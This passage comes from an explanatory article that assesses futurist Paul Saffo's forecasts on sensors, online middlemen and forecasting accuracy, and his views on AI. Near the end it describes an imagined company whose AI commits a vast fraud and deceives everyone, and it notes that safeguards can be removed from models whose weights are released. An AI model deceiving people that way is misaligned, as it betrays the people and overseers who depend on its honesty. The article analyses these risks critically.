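In the *Digerati* chapter he warned against utopian hopes for life online. The internet felt open and democratic, he said, but walls, passwords and exclusive spaces would appear as it matured. He also expected it to bring together people who should not be talking to each other, such as an extreme fundamentalist and someone with the opposite views, which he called "social dynamite."

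The walls did go up, as paywalls and private groups. Online hatred has also had grave consequences. In 2018, United Nations investigators said that social media had played a determining role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Saffo deserves credit for giving the warning when many of his peers were optimistic. But he gave no date, described no particular event, and added that most of the effects would be positive. The danger he described was quarrels between opponents, whereas much of the harm in Myanmar came from people stirring up their own side.

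In a 1997 footnote, Saffo also predicted that within two years the web would change from a place where people look up information into one where they meet other people. The web did move in that direction. A Long Now Foundation (2015) summary of one of his later talks lists Facebook, YouTube and Twitter among the personal media that overwhelmed the old television channels. But none of the three existed in 1999, and the first, Facebook, opened in 2004.

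### Sensors

The footnote comes from *Sensors* (Saffo, 1997), an essay from the institute's Ten-Year Forecast. Saffo was already using his pattern of one key component per decade, with cheap sensors as the next one. The date that mattered was when a component became cheap enough for ordinary products, which could be long after its invention.

Saffo's indicator was a wave of airbag thefts in Los Angeles. Thieves wanted the airbags because each contained an expensive accelerometer, a device that detects sudden changes in speed. Chipmakers could by then make a better one on a single chip for a couple of dollars, so airbags would soon be too cheap to steal. This is stronger evidence than the road sign in Mendocino County because it includes a price and a causal explanation.

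He then worked through the effects in order. The car had first replaced the horse, then caused traffic jams, then suburbs and finally vast urban regions, and he expected sensors to have similar layers of consequences. The essay contains unusually specific forecasts:

| Forecast in 1997 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cheap camera "eyes" for surveillance, security and games | Happened; cameras are now common in phones, doorbells and cars |
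| Airbags that detect a passenger's presence and size | Happened; American rules phased in advanced airbags by 2006 |
| Disposable video cameras as a consumer fad | An American pharmacy chain sold one from 2005, but the format soon disappeared |
| Cameras watched over by machines, in place of people looking at each other by videoconference | Half right; both became common |
| Robot aircraft that serve as "war-bots" | Largely right; the United States fired missiles from drones from 2001, with remote pilots in control |
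| Analog electronics as the exciting frontier within a decade, with digital "just a bit dull" | Did not happen |
| Digital computing as a passing phase, in perhaps 25 to 50 years | Open until 2047; digital computing still dominates |

The essay's central forecast has held up well. Accelerometers on a chip went into Nintendo's Wii controller in 2006 and the iPhone in 2007, ten years after the essay. Saffo also anticipated the loss of privacy. Lash (1997) quoted him as saying "They will always be watching" about devices with built-in sensors.

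Saffo's time frame for his sensor forecast was loose. In August 1998, Stanford News Service's *SLAC lecture on next wave in information technology* announced a talk in which he would say that sensors would shape the decade to come. In 2002, he told readers of CIO Insight that the sensor revolution would mark "this decade", which gave the forecast a few more years to come true.

### Middlemen and MSNBC

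In the late 1990s many people in business expected the web to remove middlemen by letting sellers deal directly with buyers, a change usually called "disintermediation". Saffo disagreed in the InfoWorld interview in 1997 and again in a keynote at the World Wide Web conference in Brisbane on 17 April 1998. In the keynote's abstract he forecast a process that "in the end creates more middle players than ever". He called it "disinter-remediation", but the word did not catch on.

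He explained his reasoning to Schindler, a technology journalist, that May. He said computers make each transaction cheaper, so people make more of them, including some that weren't worth the trouble before. This, he said, creates niches for new middlemen, who push out the old ones. His example was Amazon, which had become a middleman between publishers and readers and then let anyone with a website become another. Someone who recommended a book and linked to Amazon received 6 percent of the sale.

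The forecast was right about the importance of middlemen. O'Reilly's *The rise of networked platforms for physical world services* describes how Uber planned to manage hundreds of thousands of drivers with a small core of employees, and how Airbnb, with a staff of under a thousand, would soon offer more rooms than large hotel chains. Whether there are more middlemen than ever depends on what one counts as a middleman. Millions of people now earn commissions or resell goods online, but mostly through a few very large companies, and Saffo said little about that concentration of power.

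*Saffo: Leave That Middleman Alone* (1998) reports that he made a similar argument about travel in Brisbane. He said the web would increase travel instead of replacing it, because people who talk electronically for long enough end up wanting to meet. The number of airline passengers roughly tripled between 1998 and 2019, although cheaper fares and rising incomes probably explain much more of the growth than e-mail does.

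In 1998 Saffo predicted that MSNBC's website, which Microsoft and NBC owned together, would be shut down. He told Educom Review that such sites were the least interesting part of the web and that "eventually they are going to pull the plug". Microsoft sold its share in 2012, but NBC kept the site running under a new name, NBCNews.com. Saffo gave no date, so strictly speaking the forecast can never fail, but in the ordinary sense it was wrong. In the same answer he said that Matt Drudge, a gossip reporter working with one partner and a borrowed computer, was exploring a new form of media. News outlets run by one or two people did become common. He also expected print runs of 200 copies or fewer to become economic, and print on demand later made it practical to print a single copy.

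### Why there is no accuracy score

Checking Dvorak's "most of the time" would require the full list of forecasts, which nobody outside the institute has. The published ones do not support his claim. Saffo was usually right about the direction of change, and his misses were mostly about which product would win and when. But this sample is selective. Saffo chose which essays to keep on his website, though to his credit he kept the one about the PC. Elon University's researchers picked out passages that read like predictions, and bold statements are easier to spot than cautious ones. Most of what he told clients is private.

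Even a complete list of his forecasts could not be scored numerically, because he rarely gave probabilities. Researchers often grade forecasters with the Brier score, which takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. Saffo's line "The personal computer died this month" could mean he saw a 90 percent chance that the PC would be obscure by 2000, or a 60 percent chance. Because the PC did not become obscure, the first forecast would have scored 0.81 and the second 0.36.

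His misses are also hard to identify because he wrote in the sensor essay that the most expected futures always arrive "late and in utterly unexpected ways". *Farewell Information, it's a Media Age* (2005) uses the same words in looking back at the grand visions of the 1990s. This is often true historically, but it is far too generous a standard for judging forecasts, because it allows the smartphone to count as a late and unexpected information appliance.

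In *Untangling the Future*, a 2002 article for Business 2.0, Saffo presented a map of coming technologies and told readers it would "certainly err in some ways". He added that being wrong had not hurt IBM's Thomas Watson or Bill Gates, who came to dominate industries built on trends their early forecasts had missed. These are poor examples, since both men are famous because they recovered. A computer maker that had followed Saffo's 1991 advice to stop making PCs might not have had the chance to recover.

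## Later posts, boards and his views on the Singularity and AI

### Discern and Singularity University

Saffo co-founded Discern Analytics, which sold data alerts to professional investors, and was its managing director of foresight. The idea came from a study for the US military. Saffo had served on the study's committee with Harry Blount, a former Lehman Brothers analyst, who formed the company in 2009.

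Customers subscribed to a web platform that continuously scanned public and commercial data on the companies and sectors they followed. The platform alerted them when a figure crossed a threshold they had set. DISCERN (2015) called this "Signals as a Service". The company had started with the energy industry, had raised $20 million and was adding property, retail and banking. Its recruiting profile on Hired, a job site, describes its customers as Wall Street analysts, fund managers and traders who had been checking many separate sources several times a day.

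These alerts only loosely resemble Saffo's indicators. A threshold flags a change in something someone has already thought to measure, whereas the road sign in Mendocino County interested Saffo because he had not been looking for it.

It is unclear what Saffo did at Discern or for how long. The 2015 announcement presents Blount as the founder and does not mention Saffo. His title at Discern appears in a speaker's biography for TIGER 21, an investors' network, and in an interview with The Independent. The interview mentions Siri on the iPhone 4S, which suggests that it dates from late 2011 or 2012. By about June 2018, a biography for Asteroid Day, a campaign about asteroid risks, listed Discern among his former posts. Wikipedia's *Discern Group Inc*, which an editor proposed deleting in 2025, reports that a new company bought some of Discern's assets in 2016 and that it may no longer exist.

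Singularity University was a more surprising choice for someone who avoids advocating a particular future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. Despite its name, it is a company and does not grant ordinary degrees. The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee, so a forecaster could not draw a useful cone of uncertainty beyond it. Kurzweil expects it in 2045.

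Saffo was a founding faculty member and chaired the track on future studies and forecasting. His Asteroid Day biography lists him as the current chair, but *About Paul* now lists the position among his former posts. Teaching there did not commit him to Kurzweil's date, and his own writing on AI gives no date.

### Advisory posts

| Organisation | Post | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Long Now Foundation | Board member by June 2000 | Past; now emeritus |
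| Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology | Founding chairman of the science advisory board | Past by about 2018 |
| National Research Council | Member of the committee on disruptive technologies, which issued two reports dated 2010 | Past |
| Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank | Nonresident senior fellow | Unclear; probably past |
| Stimson Center, a security think tank | Distinguished fellow | Current, according to his own website |

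The biographies conflict most over Saffo's Atlantic Council fellowship. His website lists it as a past post, while the Atlantic Council and the Long Now Foundation's biography present it as current. The council's page also lists him as chair of the track at Singularity University, so it seems to be years out of date. The Long Now biography is harder to dismiss because it correctly describes his Stanford job as over. He was still writing for the council in October 2021, when it published his essay on civil aviation after the pandemic.

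The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's research director wanted a system that would warn them of disruptive technologies, including those from consumer markets. In its first report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010), the committee agreed with Saffo that forecasting is valuable for reducing surprise, not for predicting accurately. But it also wanted the system to keep old forecasts so that users could compare methods and measure their accuracy.

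The glossary of the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) defines an "accountable prediction" as one with an end date and a claim that people could bet on. Saffo seldom made such predictions. One system the committee examined, X2, was built by the Institute for the Future and had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis.

### Bill Joy and "Little Brother"

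In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could let small groups cause mass destruction, and that intelligent robots might replace humanity. He proposed giving up some lines of research. Two months later, Saffo told The Japan Times that people were adjusting to technology better than they thought, and that their unease was part of "the process of evolution".

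Saffo sounded calmer than Joy, but he agreed that much of the danger was real. "The danger isn't Big Brother, but Little Brother," he said, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He expected terror to become "deeper and more subtle than we can imagine" and said nothing could be done about it. That is an odd conclusion for someone who thinks forecasting helps people change outcomes.

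He proposed a new global ethic to help people choose well among the options technology gave them. He also wanted those who watch others to be visible themselves, arguing that anonymity takes away people's sense of shame. Such an ethic might restrain companies and governments, but it would hardly have stopped Aum, whose members had already rejected the ethics of everyone around them. Joy's proposal at least addressed that case, although it required every country to give up the same research.

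### The Singularity Summit

Saffo spoke at the second Singularity Summit, held in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007 by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with making advanced AI safe. The Long Now Foundation's *Singularity Summit* (2007) announced his appearance. An attendee who wrote about it for the foundation had expected to hear what lay ahead as technology accelerated, but Saffo talked about poetry.

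He argued that artists and poets overwhelmingly imagine a bad future with machines, and that people who can only imagine an awful future will get one. He then read the one hopeful piece he could find about a world run by computers, Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". In the poem, computers share meadows and forests with animals, and people no longer have to work and return to nature under the machines' care. A reporter in the audience posted the whole poem in Reason's *A Thought From the Singularity Summit* and wrote that he really liked it.

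Saffo thought, plausibly, that teenagers grow up to build some of what they read about in science fiction. But frightening stories can also prevent what they describe. After Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, he asked his generals whether something like it could happen, and his question led to an early presidential directive on computer security. Hopeful fiction was also more common than Saffo suggested. Iain M. Banks had been publishing novels about people living happily alongside far more intelligent machines since 1987.

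The philosopher John Giordano argues in *Chiron and the Machines of Loving Grace* that people have little reason to expect AI to restore harmony with nature, because they mostly program it to serve political competition and an economic system that is destroying the environment. This is a fair challenge to a talk that offered a poem as its model. Giordano also cites a 2015 essay in counting Saffo among thinkers who accept that AI will inevitably escape human control. But in the cited passage, Saffo only sets aside the question of whether superintelligence will appear and asks how people will live among autonomous machines.

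### The best forecasters will be computers

Saffo's clearest forecast about AI, in his 2008 essay for Edge, was that he expected the best forecasters to be machines in the "not too distant future". He called these machines "prediction engines". He wrote that he had been "mistaken" to think, when he began his career, that computers might take jobs from economists and financial analysts but not from people like him. Forecasters at the time assumed that mathematical tools could not do qualitative work.

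He gave three indicators: the growth of quantitative analysis in finance, governments' use of computer systems for horizon scanning, and the steady increase in computing power. He thought online prediction markets, which already combined people and machines, would be a temporary stage, like the human "computers" who did calculations for large projects before electronic machines replaced them. He expected the engines to use the growing amount of data that people and sensors were putting online. They would never be perfect, he thought, but it was "a sure bet" that they would do far better than people.

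Two years later, Saffo's own National Research Council committee was more conservative. In its first report, it advised leaving pattern recognition, interpreting language, intuition and qualitative analysis to humans, because humans were best at them. Saffo's essay looks more accurate than this advice, because the systems that now forecast well use language models, which learned from the kind of vast online record he had described.

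In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The win is strong evidence that Saffo was right about the direction, but weaker evidence that machines are better on average, because a contest with many entrants rewards luck as well as skill.

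*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides a better test by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
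|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, scoring −12.08. Even so, progress was fast enough to change minds in the field. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he judged them close to human performance.

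Machines had therefore roughly caught up with top forecasters eighteen years after Saffo's essay, but they were not yet "far better". He gave no date, so he may still be right about that too. His 2008 claim is hard to judge from these contests because it was about qualitative forecasting. The contests use narrow questions with definite answers, like the one about a North Korean rocket that he dismissed to Tetlock, and these are easier to score.

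Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers want to know how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are closer to what a company planning for several possible futures would ask Saffo.

### Engineers, Druids and autonomous machines

In *The Coming Fight Between Engineers And Druids*, an essay for Edge, Saffo (2013) described two camps in arguments over technology. Druids want to slow down and undo the damage of industrialisation, while Engineers want to solve its problems with more technology. He counted Greens and opponents of genetically modified crops as Druids, and libertarians and believers in the Singularity as Engineers. He wrote that when someone dumped iron dust in the Pacific off British Columbia to absorb carbon, Engineers were intrigued, while Druids considered it pollution.

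Saffo considered both Druids and Engineers foolish, because the past cannot return and every technology brings hidden problems. He advised readers to start by noticing which way they lean. Someone whose first thought about a driverless car is that it must be unsafe leans Druid, while someone who wonders why people are allowed to drive at all leans Engineer. Knowing this, readers can treat their instinct as a useful hunch instead of a conclusion.

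This is good advice for an individual, but the two camps are a poor guide to the argument about AI. Saffo thought Engineers tended to come from technology and Druids from anthropology, biology or the earth sciences. But Joy, a leading computer scientist, wanted to stop some research, and many of the people who warn about advanced AI also work on it. The middle ground also doesn't settle which technologies to slow down or by how much. David Clemens, who heard Saffo use the metaphor at a conference on advanced AI and nanotechnology, saw less difference between the camps and called both utopian in *Things to Come* (Clemens, 2010).

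Saffo's treatment of religion is also inconsistent. In 2013 he classed Christian fundamentalists as Druids, and therefore as fools. But according to Cannon's report of his November 2008 talk, Saffo asked the audience who thought further ahead than most people, and told the many who raised their hands that they were wrong. He said religious fundamentalists were the best long-term thinkers, because people like Jesus and Buddha had started changes that lasted. The two views are compatible if someone can be foolish about technology and still plan for centuries, but Saffo's essay does not make this distinction.

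In a later, more personal essay for Edge, *What Will Be The Place Of Humans In A World*, Saffo (2015) wrote that both a world with robust AI and a world without it terrified him. He argued that technology had made the world too complex for people to understand or manage, so they needed "allies and agents" to avoid catastrophe. AI systems already flew aircraft, ran factories and influenced who got a job interview. He expected later ones to fire weapons and formulate policy long before any superintelligence arrived.

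Saffo's argument for needing AI is incomplete. If machines that people do not understand caused the complexity, adding more of them could make it worse. Simpler or slower systems might also reduce the danger, but he does not consider them. His point about timing is stronger, because people can give a machine important decisions before it surpasses human intelligence in general.

Most of the essay is about empathy. Saffo argued that people see minds everywhere and once filled the world with elves and trolls. He expected them to do the same with software and give digital beings legal standing before the machines were especially capable. He compared this to an Argentine court's recent decision to grant rights to an orangutan. So far, Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

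He also thought that people would come to see intelligence as a continuum. Slime mould had found its way through a maze to food, and a drop of oil had moved through one towards an acidic gel. These experiments show that simple processes can solve problems. He went on to suggest that such processes carry the "spark of sentience", but the experiments do not show this, because solving a maze is different from having experiences.

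The essay's most specific forecast was that autonomous machines would "soon" outnumber people in the physical world. It said bots already outnumbered human users on the web, but estimates at the time measured bots' share of traffic, not their number. In the mid-2020s, factories had about five million industrial robots. Even with tens of millions of robot vacuums, robots were still far fewer than the world's eight billion people.

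### The 2025 essay for Elon University

Elon University asked experts how AI might change human traits and behaviour by 2035. Nearly 200 wrote essays between late December 2024 and the start of February 2025, according to the Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035*. Saffo (2025) replied that precise forecasts were futile because the most important causes had not happened yet, and offered "speculative probes" instead. He warned that parts were "intentionally misleading", for brevity and to provoke thought, but did not identify them. Some claims are clearly more serious than others:

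| Claim | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Synthetic minds vastly outnumber people | Forecast, but it needs a rule for counting |
| AI companions displace friends and family for some people | Forecast |
| People with modest skills can create terrible weapons well before 2035 | Forecast with a deadline |
| People rely on personal "anti-AI AIs" for protection | Forecast |
| Robotic weapons vastly outnumber human fighters | Forecast |
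| An AI actor wins an Oscar in 2035 | Provocation, though easy to check |
| A $10 trillion company has no employees, and its AI commits a vast fraud | Forecast about outsourcing, with an invented ending |
| A new religion has an AI messiah and an Alan Turing chatbot as its prophet | Provocation |
| Most people can no longer read books on their own | Provocation |
| Spellcheckers are still terrible | Joke |

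The claim about numbers depends on what counts as one mind. The total could quickly pass the human population if every running copy of a chatbot is a separate mind, but may never do so if all copies of one model are a single mind. Saffo calls these systems "synthetic sentiences" but dismisses the debate over whether they are really intelligent as sterile, since people will treat them as if they were. That is reasonable if the only concern is how people behave, but not for the rights he discussed in 2015, because whether a machine can suffer matters to the machine itself. Relying on how people respond to machines could give legal protection to a charming product without feelings and deny it to a dull one that has them.

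Saffo's forecast about attachment to AI is the best supported. He expected assistants in cars, phones and watches to advise people on everything, and psychologists to worry that some users trusted them more than their families. He thought children might miss out on social development, and some adults would withdraw almost completely to live with characters from video games or recreations of dead relatives. He had noticed the tendency early, in the survey of people who named their robot vacuums. But by January 2025 much of this was already happening, and the open question was how common such attachments would become. Companion apps had millions of users, and in October 2024 a Florida mother had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

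In his most alarming claim, he returns to "Little Brother". He argued that the difficulty of getting fissile material has kept nuclear weapons out of most hands, but that nothing comparable limits AI. He predicted that well before 2035, anyone with modest technical skills would be able to use AI to make new biological forms or "perhaps even a homebrew nuke", and that one angry teenager might bring down civilisation.

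The nuclear example fails by his own reasoning, because an AI can explain how to build a bomb but cannot supply the uranium. Biology is a more serious worry because the materials are easier to get, though the need for laboratory skill and the screening of DNA orders are still obstacles. He also exaggerated when he wrote that no credible limits exist. Developers can restrict access to a model they run on their own computers, but once they release its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards.

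Saffo's answer is more AI. He expected people to carry guardian systems that protect their privacy and independence from hostile systems, and thought that only "armies" of these guardians could contain the danger from a lone attacker. The idea is plausible for fraud and surveillance, where software can block a message or detect an intruder. It would do much less against a released virus, because stopping one requires vaccines, clean air and early detection. He also expected the rich to own the most guardians, which would leave other people more exposed. A guardian also has to be trustworthy. In his story of the fraudulent company, the company's own AI deceives everyone, and only another AI can trace what it did.
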